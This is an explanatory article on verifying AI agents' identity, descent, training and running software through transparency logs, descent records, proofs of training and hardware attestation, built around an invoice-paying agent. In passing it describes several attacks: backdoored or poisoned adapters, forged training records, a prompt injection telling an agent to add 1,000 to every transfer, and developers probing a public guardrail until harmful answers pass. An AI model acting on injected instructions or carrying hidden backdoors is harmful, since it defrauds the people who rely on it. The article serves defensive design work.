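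The registry can't easily end such a deception because no consistency proof can connect the two logs. It must keep showing the bank the second log indefinitely. If the bank and the developer ever compare tree heads, they will find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the registry, which is evidence anyone can check. But a bank and a software company have little reason to compare tree heads.

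Witnesses compare tree heads on behalf of the developer and the bank. In the 1F916 Protocol Project's design, a witness is an independent party that regularly fetches the latest tree head, checks the registry's signature, and demands a consistency proof from the last tree head it saw. If both checks pass, the witness countersigns the new tree head and publishes its signature where the registry can't write. An honest witness that has countersigned the log shown to the developer won't countersign a conflicting log shown to the bank, so the bank notices that the countersignature is missing.

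Requiring more countersignatures makes it harder for the registry to get two conflicting logs accepted. If there are $n$ witnesses and the bank and the developer each require signatures from $t$ of them, at least $2t - n$ witnesses must have signed both logs for both to pass. With five witnesses, the registry would need three dishonest ones at a threshold of four, but only one at a threshold of three.

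The project's highest verdict, "witnessed", requires only one countersignature, from a witness the verifier chooses. If the bank and the developer choose different witnesses, the registry can show each witness a different log, and the deception lasts until somebody compares the published countersignatures. The bank and the developer would do better to agree on a common set of witnesses.

A witness also needs a record of an earlier tree head. On its first visit it has none to compare with, so its countersignature shows only that the registry signed something, and a registry could make a later visit count as a first one by renaming the log. The project therefore doesn't count first-visit signatures towards "witnessed". On later visits, a witness checks only that entries have been added to the log and that none have been changed or removed. It would still countersign if the registry had entered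 the thief's version 3 in the public log, and the developer would have to find that entry.

### Withdrawn versions

An append-only log keeps the entries of bad versions too. Suppose the developer discovers that version 2 sometimes pays an invoice twice. It registers version 3 and adds an entry that withdraws version 2. The wholesaler updates its server, but after a crash an engineer restores version 2 from a backup. This is called a rollback, and an attacker who knows about the flaw could cause one on purpose. The server sends version 2's entry to the bank, with an inclusion proof under today's tree head. The proof passes because it shows only that the entry is in the log, not whether a later entry withdraws it.

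The bank itself has to look for the cancellation. It could read all new entries, as the developer does, and keep a list of withdrawn versions. Or the registry could maintain a second hash tree, sorted by agent name, with one leaf for each agent's current version and status. The bank could then confirm an agent's current version and status with a single inclusion proof, provided that somebody checks the second tree against the log.

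Neither method helps if the bank accepts an old tree head. The wholesaler could save one from the day before the withdrawal and present it with version 2's entry and status, all of them genuine. The bank should therefore reject any tree head that is older than, say, an hour or has fewer entries than the last one it accepted. A withdrawn version could then still get through for roughly as long as the age limit. If the limit is very short, an outage at the registry would also stop the wholesaler's payments.

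*Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)* (Burls, 2026) makes freshness checks optional. A verifier may set a maximum age, and may reject a tree head whose timestamp is no later than that of the last one it saw from the same log. Taken literally, the second rule would reject an agent whose certificate comes from the same batch as the previous caller's, because both present the same tree head. Rejecting only earlier timestamps would avoid this.

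Keys also need to be revocable. The 1F916 Protocol Project records each key revocation as a log entry and states that anyone can then tell whether a signature came before or after it. This is true only of signatures that are also in the log. Someone who steals a key can put any date on a signature made outside the log, so the bank should go by when it issued its nonce.

### Three designs and what they register

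The *Agent Record* and MTAC are both individual Internet-Drafts, which are proposals, not standards. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the third design, ERC-8004, as a standard for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025.

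| | Agent Record | MTAC | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it registers | A public key and a history of events | A description, optionally with a key | A description |
| Hash of weights or code | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Against split views | Independent witnesses | No full protection | The blockchain's shared ledger |
| Status in October 2026 | Individual draft, expires 13 February 2027 | Individual draft, expires 22 January 2027 | Draft, with two of its three registries in use |

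None of the three would tell the bank which weights belong to version 2 unless the developer added that information.

The *Agent Record* comes closest. It states that the registry is "NOT a trusted party", and it lets an agent "seal" outside data, usually its memory, by logging a SHA-256 hash. A developer could presumably seal the agent's root the same way. The registry must also disclose who holds each key, so the bank would see that the wholesaler's platform controls the key. The project concedes that an operator can still direct an agent however it likes, and claims only that the operator can no longer deny having changed the record. According to the project, its own registry serves more than 600 agents and publishes a tree head every five minutes. Nobody outside the project has yet built a verifier from the document alone.

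MTAC aims to issue certificates efficiently. An issuer collects many agents' details, builds one hash tree over them and signs only the tree head. It signs with ML-DSA-65, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, unlike the elliptic-curve keys in the *Agent Record*. An ML-DSA-65 signature is large, at 3,309 bytes, but a bank that deals with hundreds of agents from one batch needs it only once, plus a short inclusion proof for each agent. The bank can check everything offline.

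Each MTAC certificate has six fields: a format version, the agent's identifier, its sponsor, its declared permissions, and a start and an end date. The permissions are the applicant's own claims. Unless the certificate also commits to a key, anyone who copies it can use it. Burls specifies no way to revoke a certificate, and his list of mandatory checks doesn't include checking whether the end date has passed, so the bank would have to add that step. He acknowledges that the witness protects against theft of the issuer's key but doesn't rule out split views. The published verifier doesn't check the witness's signature yet.

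ERC-8004 is the only one of the three with many registered agents. Each agent is a token on the blockchain that points to a registration file with a name, a description and web addresses. Thousands of computers maintain the ledger, which makes it hard to show different people different versions, but a bank that gets the data from a single company still has to trust that company. If the pointer is an ordinary web address, the agent's owner can replace the file without leaving a trace on the blockchain. A pointer that contains the file itself or its hash prevents this.

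*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 53% had no file. The number of registered agents is therefore a poor measure of how many exist.

The tokens can also be sold. In *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, Singh (2026) warns that a buyer gets the agent's reputation along with its identity. The bank could not tell from an unchanged token number whether the same company, or the same software, was behind it.

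Early in the discussion thread on *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that the owner's signature doesn't cover an agent's language model, even though the model can greatly change the agent's behaviour. The proposal addressed this with a separate Validation Registry, where outside parties could record checks such as hardware attestations. Singh reports that the registry's designers have withdrawn it for rework. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a companion standard, is already final, but it covers an agent's wallet, website, images and blockchain code, not its model or prompt. A developer could publish a root through ERC-8004 today by storing it in the token's optional metadata.

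### Authorship and quality

A log entry shows that somebody submitted it by a certain time, but not that they wrote the agent. If an employee leaks version 2 before its release, a thief can register it first under another name, and the log will correctly show the thief's entry as older. The thief may not even need the files, because anyone can copy a published root into their own entry. The developer can expose a copied root by including a leaf with the developer's name in the tree. If the thief has the files and builds a new tree, the developer needs evidence from outside the registry, such as contracts or dated drafts.

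Registration doesn't make the original trustworthy either. If a contractor hid a backdoor in the adapter before release, the registered adapter contains the backdoor, and every exact copy will match it. According to the specification on Ethereum's site, ERC-8004 can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. An auditor can add a signed entry stating that it tested the agent with this root. The bank then knows whose judgement it is relying on and which files that judgement covers.

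## Recording descent, copies and forks

When the developer withdraws version 2 over its double payments, the bank wants to know which other agents descend from it and may have the same fault. The roots don't show this, so somebody has to record the relationship in a form that outsiders can check.

Papers on the subject call this relationship lineage, but some also use the word for an agent's action history, the record of what it has done. An agent can have a complete action history and no recorded ancestor, or the reverse.

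### Action history

Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, use "lineage" to mean action history. An agent signs a short event for each action. The event contains the agent's ID, a unique number, the time, the type of action (their example is "approve_invoice") and a hash of the context, such as the policy and version in force. An append-only log collects the events in a hash tree and publishes signed tree heads. A separate "Proof Server" checks the inclusion and consistency proofs and signs the result, so other parties can rely on its signature instead of repeating the checks.

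Malkapuram and colleagues' worked example is the authorisation of a cloud service for US government use. Five agents and several human officials sign eleven events, and every event after the first points to its predecessor, so an assessor can trace the final authorisation back to the official who first approved the scope. The log only makes it hard to change an inventory after it is recorded. An agent can still invent an inventory, hash it and sign it, and the resulting event will be valid. Malkapuram and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that agents can't fabricate evidence without detection.

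The agent's ID in this design is

$$\mathrm{ID} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{public key} \,\|\, \text{domain} \,\|\, \text{timestamp}).$$

It doesn't commit to the weights, the prompt or the code, so if the wholesaler switches to a smaller model, the new model's actions continue the old model's history. The context hash could include the agent's root, but the wholesaler's own server would supply that value.

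### A descent record for the invoice agent

Version 2 has the same weights as version 1, a retrained adapter and a new system prompt. To document this, the developer writes a record

$$D_2 = (\text{“descent”},\; R_1,\; R_2,\; \text{change}),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the roots of the two versions, and signs it with the release key listed in version 1's registry entry. The label "descent" prevents anyone from passing off a signature that the developer made for some other purpose. Since files can't sign anything, the parent's signature always means a signature by whoever controls the parent's release key.

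| Field | What it tells the bank | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Child's root | Which files are the successor | A thief can attach the record to any software |
| Parent's root | Which version the successor comes from | The bank doesn't know whose flaws to look for |
| Description of the change | What the developer says it altered | The bank has to treat everything as possibly new |
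| Parent's signature | The key holder accepts this successor | Anyone can claim version 1 as a parent |

The developer's signature has to cover all the fields together. If it covered only the child's root, someone could keep the signature and substitute a different parent.

The bank can check part of the description by comparing the leaves of the two trees. Only the adapter and prompt leaves should differ, provided the developer reuses the old salt for any secret component that hasn't changed. The bank can't learn from this comparison what the new adapter does.

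Matching leaves are evidence that two agents share files, which is weaker than evidence that one descends from the other. Two competing invoice agents may contain the same weights only because both developers downloaded the same open model. If the model's maker has published a hash of it, the match also shows that both agents build on that model. This check doesn't require the maker's signature, which matters because the maker of a popular open model is unlikely to sign a record for every adapter that strangers produce. If a developer retrains the weights instead of adding an adapter, practically every chunk changes and the link to the original model can't be checked this way.

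The parent's signature adds little when one company publishes both versions, because that company has already signed version 2's entry. It becomes important when another company makes the child. Suppose a consultancy adapts version 2 for hospitals and registers the result under its own name. Without the developer's signature, a hospital's bank has only the consultancy's word that the developer approved the adaptation. The consultancy should sign the record too, because otherwise the developer could claim a rival's successful agent as a descendant of its own.

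For longer chains, each record can include the hash of the parent's descent record. The newest record then commits to the entire ancestry, and the bank checks the signatures generation by generation until it reaches a version it trusts. If all the records are in the public log, anyone can also find the registered descendants of a faulty version.

### Parents that never agreed

*Trustless Provenance Trees* (Moore, 2026) describes a system that deliberately omits the parent's signature. Moore founded AnchorRegistry, a register of digital works on the Base blockchain where any entry can name any earlier entry as its parent. The blockchain program checks only that the parent exists. Moore compares this to academic citation, which doesn't require the cited author's permission either.

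That seems sensible for datasets and articles, but it would let a thief register a doctored "version 3" of the invoice agent under the genuine version 2. Moore calls this malicious child attachment and acknowledges that cryptography doesn't prevent it. Anyone can report the false child to AnchorRegistry, which then hides that entry and all its descendants in its own index. The entry remains on the blockchain, so a bank that reads the blockchain directly also has to look for the cancellation.

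AnchorRegistry does offer a way to prove who started a tree. The user's browser generates a secret key $K$, and the blockchain stores

$$T = H(K \,\|\, R) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi_i = H(K \,\|\, C_i),$$

where $R$ is here the identifier of the tree's first entry and $C_i$ that of entry $i$. Someone who later presents $K$ can show that the same secret lies behind the tree and each of the user's entries in it. A bank could use this to separate the developer's own versions from a stranger's additions. The difficulty is that the developer has to reveal $K$ to prove anything, and whoever has seen $K$ can then make the same claim. A digital signature doesn't have this problem.

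AnchorRegistry submits all entries on its users' behalf, and Moore argues that the values $\Phi_i$ settle any dispute over whether it acted without permission. If a user denies having made an entry but can't produce a matching $K$, he dismisses the denial as equivalent to claiming that the hash function is broken. A simpler explanation is that AnchorRegistry filled in a random value. The blockchain program would accept it, because it checks only that the value isn't zero.

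### Agents that create agents

A running agent can also start other agents, and then there may be no developer around to sign a record. In *Proof-of-Descendancy*, a bachelor thesis at TU Delft, Ahmed (2026) looks at self-replicating copies of the agent program OpenClaw and points out that having a key doesn't show whether an agent is an authorised descendant of a trusted original.

The thesis starts from hierarchical key derivation, a technique from cryptocurrency wallets. According to Project Eleven's *Lattice HD Wallets*, a single master seed generates an entire tree of key pairs, in one of two ways. Hardened derivation requires the parent's private key, whereas in non-hardened derivation the child's public key follows from the parent's public data alone. On an elliptic curve, with $k$ as the parent's private key and $G$ as the curve's fixed base point, the non-hardened keys of child $i$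 are

$$k_i = k + t_i, \qquad K_i = K + t_i\,G.$$

Here $K = kG$ is the parent's public key and $t_i$ is a hash of $K$, $i$ and a value called the chain code. Anyone with the parent's public data can recompute $K_i$ and confirm that it derives from $K$. But an attacker who has the same data and steals the child's private key $k_i$ can compute the parent's private key, $k = k_i - t_i$. This is a serious risk for agents that run on other people's machines.

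Hardened derivation avoids the problem, but the child's public key looks unrelated to the parent's, so outsiders cannot use the derivation as evidence. In either case, whoever holds the master seed can recompute the children's private keys and sign in their names.

The proof of descent therefore has to come from somewhere else, which in Ahmed's design is a certificate for the child's key, signed by the parent. A verifier follows the certificates up to an origin it trusts, checks for revocations, and verifies each agent's claimed capabilities. A sensible rule is that a child may never have more authority than its parent, so an invoice agent with a 10,000-euro limit can't create one with a limit of 100,000. Revoking a parent because its key was stolen should probably also cut off its existing children, since the thief may have signed some of their certificates.

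Ahmed also combines many certificates into a hash tree and anchors the root in the Bitcoin blockchain, so one transaction covers the whole batch. An anchor shows that the data existed by a certain time, but not that the parent authorised the child, and Ahmed treats the certificates as the main evidence. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof*, an Internet-Draft from September 2026, proposes using anchors for model weights, to reassure regulators who suspect a lab of backdating its registration.

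In Ahmed's tests of a prototype, valid proofs passed and malformed and adversarial ones failed. Proof size and checking time grew predictably with the number of generations, as expected, since each generation adds a certificate. As a rough estimate, a certificate with two public keys, a signature and 100 bytes of other data takes about 230 bytes, and an inclusion proof for a batch of 1,000 adds another 320. Ten generations would therefore need about 5.5 kB.

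Ahmed only simulated the Bitcoin part. On the real network, a new block appears about every ten minutes and cautious users wait for several, so a verifier that required an anchor might delay a newly created agent by an hour. The thesis shows that the parts work together, but independent attackers would need to test how secure the design is.

### Did the training really happen?

In the descent record for version 2, the developer might claim to have trained the new adapter from the old one on 10,000 of last year's invoices. The signature shows that the developer made this claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. The developer could have bought the adapter, or left the training to a contractor who secretly added invoices to teach the agent to trust one particular supplier.

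Where no records exist, a model's behaviour may give clues to its descent. *LLM DNA*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, notes that the relationships among millions of language models are often undocumented, and tries to trace them from how the models function. Similar behaviour can suggest a common ancestor, but it doesn't reliably show which invoices a developer used in training. To show that, the developer needs to prove the training itself.

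**Zero-knowledge proofs of training.** A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, applies such proofs to LoRA, a common way of making adapters. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

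Each training step consists of running the model on an example, working backwards to see how each adapter weight affected the error, and adjusting the adapter. Most of this is matrix multiplication. To prove that $Z = XY$, the prover turns each matrix into a polynomial (written with a tilde) that agrees with its entries at points made of zeros and ones. The verifier picks random values $u$ and $v$, and the prover has to show that

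$$\tilde Z(u,v) = \sum_{w} \tilde X(u,w)\,\tilde Y(w,v),$$

where $w$ runs over all strings of zeros and ones of the right length. The sumcheck protocol removes one variable at a time. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in one variable that should add up to the previous claim, and the verifier replaces the variable with a random number. At the end only a single value of each polynomial is left to check against the prover's commitments. A matrix with 4,096 rows takes a few dozen rounds at most, and since the random numbers come from a set of about $2^{254}$, a cheating prover has practically no chance of getting through.

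Some steps use operations other than addition and multiplication, such as exponentials. For these, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table with 65,536 entries.

The method works on models with up to 13 billion weights, but it uses a lot of resources. Liao and colleagues measured the resources needed for one training step with one example on a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics chip. The last two rows of the table show their figures multiplied by 10,000, assuming that every example needs the same resources.

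| | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the proof | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Generating the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |
| Verification | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Proof and commitments for 10,000 invoices | 32 days | 93 days |
| Verification for 10,000 invoices | 5 hours | 10 hours |

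The prover could divide the work among many chips, but the invoice agent's 64 GiB weights file holds about 34 billion 16-bit weights, more than twice as many as the largest model tested. Developers also often train on the same data several times. A bank is unlikely to demand such a proof for an agent that approves invoices of up to 10,000 euros.

Even a complete set of proofs leaves gaps that the developer has to close. The proofs must form an unbroken chain from the old adapter to the new one, because an adapter that starts with a backdoor can keep it through a few honest training steps. The starting and final adapters in the proofs must also match the ones in the agent's hash trees. For instance, each adapter's leaf can include the commitment that the proof uses. Finally, the proofs keep the training data secret. If the contractor adds poisoned invoices, the proofs are still valid, because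 training on those invoices did produce the adapter. To prevent this, an auditor would need to inspect the data and register a commitment to it before training starts.

**Repeating part of the training.** *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) is a cheaper approach without cryptographic proofs. The developer saves the weights $W_t$ at regular intervals, along with the order of the training data and the settings. The verifier loads a saved state, repeats the next $k$ steps, and compares its result $W'_{t+k}$ with the developer's next saved state. The two rarely agree exactly, since graphics chips introduce small differences, so the verifier accepts if

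$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) < \delta,$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this requires the verifier to have the data and the weights. To save time, the verifier checks only the intervals with the largest changes, on the theory that fabricated records contain suspicious jumps.

A thief who has a finished adapter can exploit the tolerance to forge a training record for it. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed choosing a convenient starting point and placing invented states on a straight line from there to the finished weights. If the distance is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, a dozen equal steps are enough. The thief then alters the training data so that it barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats an interval, the weights end up almost where they began, within 0.1 of the next invented state.

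Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on generous settings, such as a tolerance of 10% after 100 steps. They couldn't get it to work when both numbers were ten times smaller. The verifier chooses these settings, but they also developed attacks that worked across different settings and needed much less computation. They also showed that checking only the largest changes lets an attacker determine which intervals the verifier checks.

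Choosing the intervals at random would address that weakness. The problem with the tolerance is harder to fix. Fang and colleagues argue that setting it in a provably safe way requires a better theory of how small errors spread during training, and that nobody has ruled out using a finished model to invent a record with little computation. They see some promise in having developers commit to their data and records early. This hinders a thief who obtains the adapter only after its release, but is less effective against a dishonest developer, who can commit to an invented record from the start.

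For version 2, a trusted auditor could watch the training or repeat all of it, since training an adapter takes much less compute than training a whole model. If the auditor's adapter behaves much like the original, that is decent evidence that the original was trained as claimed, even if the weights differ slightly, but it doesn't rule out a small backdoor.

### Copies with the same key

Suppose the wholesaler copies version 2, including its private key, to a second server. The clone has the same root, registry entry and ancestors. If two banks each send a nonce to a different server, both get a valid signature from the registered agent, and neither can tell that there are two copies.

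The wholesaler may have an innocent reason, such as a busy month. But if each bank allows payments of up to 50,000 euros a day, relying on the agent to keep its total across banks below that amount, two copies with separate memories can spend 100,000. The second server might also belong to a thief. Descent records don't help, because a clone can present its original's certificates along with the key.

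One answer is to keep the key in a chip designed to prevent its extraction. The Internet-Draft *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) ties each agent to a security chip, smart card or similar device, whose key it describes as impossible to extract or clone. Someone who wants a hundred identities would have to buy a hundred devices. "Impossible" is somewhat overstated, since researchers have extracted keys from some devices of this kind, but such a chip does stop a thief who gets only a copy of the disk. It doesn't limit how many copies of an agent use the same key, so the wholesaler can still connect both servers to one chip and have it sign for either.

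### Two successors to one state

The agent can make cloning detectable by linking each signed message to the one before it. Let $m_n$ be its $n$th payment instruction and define its state as

$$s_n = H(n \,\|\, s_{n-1} \,\|\, m_n).$$

With each payment, the agent signs the payment number $n$, the previous state and the instruction. Suppose the wholesaler clones the agent after payment 41. The original then instructs the first bank to pay 8,000 euros to a brickworks as payment 42. The clone instructs the second bank to pay 9,500 euros to a haulier, also as payment 42. Both messages have $s_{41}$ as the previous state, and both signatures are valid. Anyone with the public key can compare the two messages and confirm that the agent's history has split in two, which is called a fork.

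A plain counter would be easier to get around, because one server could use the even numbers and the other the odd ones without ever repeating a number. With chained states, each message depends on the one before, so the two servers would have to exchange states after every payment and would then share one history. The banks care little how many machines are involved, but they need a single history to enforce a common daily limit.

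Each bank on its own sees nothing wrong, though. If the first bank receives payments 42 and 45, it can't tell whether 43 and 44 went to other banks or never existed. The banks need a common log. Before paying, a bank could require evidence that payment 42 is in the log and is the only successor to $s_{41}$. An inclusion proof shows only that the payment is in the log. To ensure that each state has only one successor, the registry can add each agent's latest state to its sorted tree of current versions and refuse any message that doesn't build on that state. For some blockchain agents, a program on the blockchain enforces the same rule by accepting only one successor to each state. An ordinary registry could still show the two banks different logs, so the banks also need witnesses.

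If a registry publishes a new tree head every five minutes, a bank must either make the wholesaler wait or pay first and check later. If it pays first, two copies can each get an invoice paid before anyone notices. That may be acceptable for small amounts, because the signed messages are good evidence for recovering the money.

A fork doesn't show which copy is the original or whether anyone meant harm. If a thief's copy reaches the log first, the registry will reject the genuine agent, but the rejection will alert the wholesaler. A server that restores yesterday's backup after a crash will also build on an old state. To avoid a false alarm, it should fetch its latest state from the log before it signs anything. It will also need another source for the memories missing from the backup.

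*NHE Identity* (Ruvalcaba, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026, ties an agent's key to an append-only hash chain that begins with the agent's creation and records changes to its configuration. It also forbids forks, but a verifier who receives just one branch can't tell whether the agent has obeyed that rule, so this design needs a shared log too. Malkapuram and colleagues have such a log, but the counter in its tree heads belongs to the log itself, and their verification steps don't check for a second event with the same predecessor, so clones could add events under one ID and each event would pass verification.

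The rule against forks applies to a running agent's history and shouldn't extend to its descent. Version 2 can have one child for hospitals and another for building suppliers, and both records can be correct. A bank needn't worry if it finds two descendants of version 2, but if it finds two different payments numbered 42, it has reason to stop paying until the wholesaler explains them.

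## Measuring what a machine has loaded

The bank can learn from the registry and the descent records which files make up version 2 and where they came from, but not what is running on the wholesaler's server. To catch a wholesaler that sends the correct root but runs the smaller model, the bank needs a measurement, which is a hash of the loaded software computed by the machine itself. The wholesaler must not be able to change the result.

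A version tag in an agent's registered fingerprint doesn't show which version is running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives the example of a regulator that permits only version 2.1 of a trading agent, whose fingerprint includes the tag "v2.1". According to the example, a version mismatch would reveal an agent secretly running a beta of version 3.0. But the registered tag would still be "v2.1" after the switch, because nothing in the design reads the version from the running agent. The paper excludes trusted hardware from its threat model and later concedes that nobody can check the registered model hash against a live agent, because the owner doesn't disclose the weights again after deployment.

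In that design, only a change in behaviour, such as slower answers or more refusals, could expose the switch, and only if the change exceeds a set tolerance. The agent signs its own performance figures, so a dishonest operator could presumably keep reporting the old ones.

### From start-up to a signed report

Remote attestation is a protocol in which hardware signs a measurement of what a machine has loaded so that a distant verifier can check it. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change by ordinary means. TEEs are already common. Phones use them to protect fingerprint data, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted hardware helps build nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

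On a server, the TEE can be an entire virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the server's own operating system sees only scrambled data. Suppose the bank insists that the invoice agent run in such a machine. At start-up, the processor hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one before starting it, and so on up to the agent. The hashes go into a register that software can extend but can't set to a value of its choice:

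$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, H(\text{component})).$$

If the register starts at zero, the invoice agent's start-up produces

$$M_1 = H(0 \,\|\, H(\text{firmware})), \qquad M_2 = H(M_1 \,\|\, H(\text{operating system})),$$

$$M_3 = H(M_2 \,\|\, H(\text{runtime code})), \qquad M_4 = H(M_3 \,\|\, H(R_2)),$$

where $R_2$ is version 2's root, which the runtime code computes from the components it is about to use.

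A doctored runtime could misreport $R_2$. But the operating system recorded the runtime's hash before starting it, and no later step can remove that hash from the register. The wholesaler would have to break the hash function to produce the expected $M_4$. This works only if every program in the chain measures the next one correctly, so the bank has to recognise all of them.

The bank then checks the machine as follows:

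1. The bank sends a nonce $n$.
2. The runtime code generates a new key pair inside the TEE and gives the processor the value $d = H(n \,\|\, K)$, where $K$ is the new public key.
3. The processor signs a report that contains $M_4$ and $d$. The chip maker has certified the key it signs with.
4. The wholesaler's server sends the bank the report, the certificates, $K$ and the list of component hashes.
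5. The bank follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root key, which it already has. It recomputes $M_4$ from the list and compares each hash with a reference value, the hash it expects for that component. For $R_2$, this is the root in the registry.
6. The bank recomputes $d$ and from then on accepts only payment instructions signed with the private key that belongs to $K$.

The nonce keeps the wholesaler from sending last month's report. The agent's registered key is still useful because the report doesn't show whose machine the bank has reached. The wholesaler can sign $K$ with the registered key to show that the machine is its own.

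### When the model runs on a graphics chip

The invoice agent's model is too large to run at a reasonable speed on an ordinary processor, so the wholesaler runs it on a graphics chip (GPU). A TEE on the processor doesn't protect the GPU's memory, so the wholesaler could let the processor measure the registered weights and then replace them with different ones on the GPU.

Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode that closes this gap. The GPU produces its own report, backed by NVIDIA's certificates, on the chip's identity, its firmware and whether it supports this mode. Software in the processor's TEE checks the report and then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. From then on, the GPU rejects requests that don't come through the channel.

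The weights themselves don't appear in the GPU's report. The runtime code hashes them inside the TEE before it sends them through the channel. To let the bank check both chips at once, it can include the GPU's report $G$ in the value that the processor signs:

$$d = H(n \,\|\, K \,\|\, H(G)).$$

The bank now depends on two chip makers instead of one.

### Measuring an agent in layers

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system along these lines built on AMD processors and an H100. Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and starts each in roughly a tenth of a second. Starting a separate virtual machine would take about 18 seconds per agent.

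Omega's processor measures only a small program called the monitor. The monitor contains the expected hashes of the firmware and the platform software, and start-up stops if either doesn't match. The platform software later measures each agent's code, model, adapters and policy (a list of permitted actions), and keeps the results. For every request, it adds hashes of the input and output and returns a new report. For the invoice agent, one report would connect a particular invoice and payment instruction to the weights and adapter that Omega had loaded.

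Measuring in layers means that the slow steps rarely need repeating.

| What Omega attests | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, including both chips | 8.3 seconds | Once per user |
| The model | 15.6 seconds | At first use |
| The agent | 1.6 seconds | At first use |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | With every request |

In their main tests, Bodea and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion weights, a file of about 8.5 GB. If the 15.6 seconds refer to that model, the invoice agent's 64 GiB would take about two minutes. The chunk tree allows several processor cores to hash chunks at once, which would be faster. Even two minutes would hardly matter to a wholesaler that restarts its server once a day.

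Excluding measurement time, each turn of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which are lighter packages without their own operating system. Much of the difference comes from the GPU's confidential mode.

Omega's prototype is less secure than its design, which runs the monitor, the platform software and the agents at three privilege levels so that an agent can't tamper with the programs that measure it. The tested version didn't have this separation, and the tests left out the measured start-up. The separation would probably add little delay (Bodea and colleagues estimate at most 0.03%), but the tests don't show that it would stop a hostile agent from falsifying its own measurement.

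They also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, and proved that a user who accepts a report has received a result from a genuine Omega instance, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the two chips' reports are sound, and it covers the protocol but not the code.

Even if the system prompt has been measured, a cleverly worded invoice may lead the model to ignore the 10,000-euro limit in it. An Omega policy can state the limit as a rule, which ordinary code outside the agent enforces on every tool call. In tests with five kinds of malicious instructions, 90% to 100% of the attacks succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them, though each policy was tailored to its attack. One attack, which told the agent to add 1,000 to every transfer, is close to invoice fraud. Omega stopped it only by asking the user to confirm each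 transfer, and the bank's arrangement is meant to make such confirmations unnecessary.

### Measuring only the guardrail

A developer may not want anyone to measure its agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring only the guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An open-source wrapper containing the guardrail starts in a TEE, and the hardware measures the wrapper before it loads the developer's private agent. For each answer $r$ to an input $x$, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with $H(x, r)$.

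The user learns that this guardrail screened this answer, but not which agent produced it. The developer could replace the prompt or the whole agent without changing the measurement. For the bank, this would prove that a published check of payment limits had run, but not that version 2 had approved the invoice.

Jin and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw agents on Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs offered by Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agents used GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the TEE never held the main model's weights. The wrapper's public code shows which service the agent calls and how, but the user has to trust that service to run the right model.

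| | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check of a chat message | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answering the message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check of an answer | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answering the factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The times varied a lot between requests, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Creating a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The main extra expense was the server, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent because the TEE needs much more memory. That is about 140 dollars a month, which is a lot for a hobbyist running a chatbot but not for a company.

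Jin and colleagues also altered the guardrail's code, the report and the answer in 210 trials, and verification failed each time, as it should with a sound hash function and signature.

They warn against presenting such a proof as a proof of safety. The safety guardrail they tested caught only 54% of the unsafe messages. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also test harmful answers against it until some get through. Their example is a financial news agent that shows a valid proof while misleading its users. They advise asking for proofs of guardrails that the research community has tested well, which helps only if users know which ones those are.

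### Identities from a cloud provider

AWS has introduced a preview of verifiable identities for agents and other software, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. AWS issues each identity based on attestation information from the service that runs the program. The preview covers Amazon's container service and AgentCore, its service for hosting agents. A company can use the identities to control what each agent may do and to see in its logs which agent did what. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that at its re:Invent conference, AWS also presented IAM for Agents, a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity.

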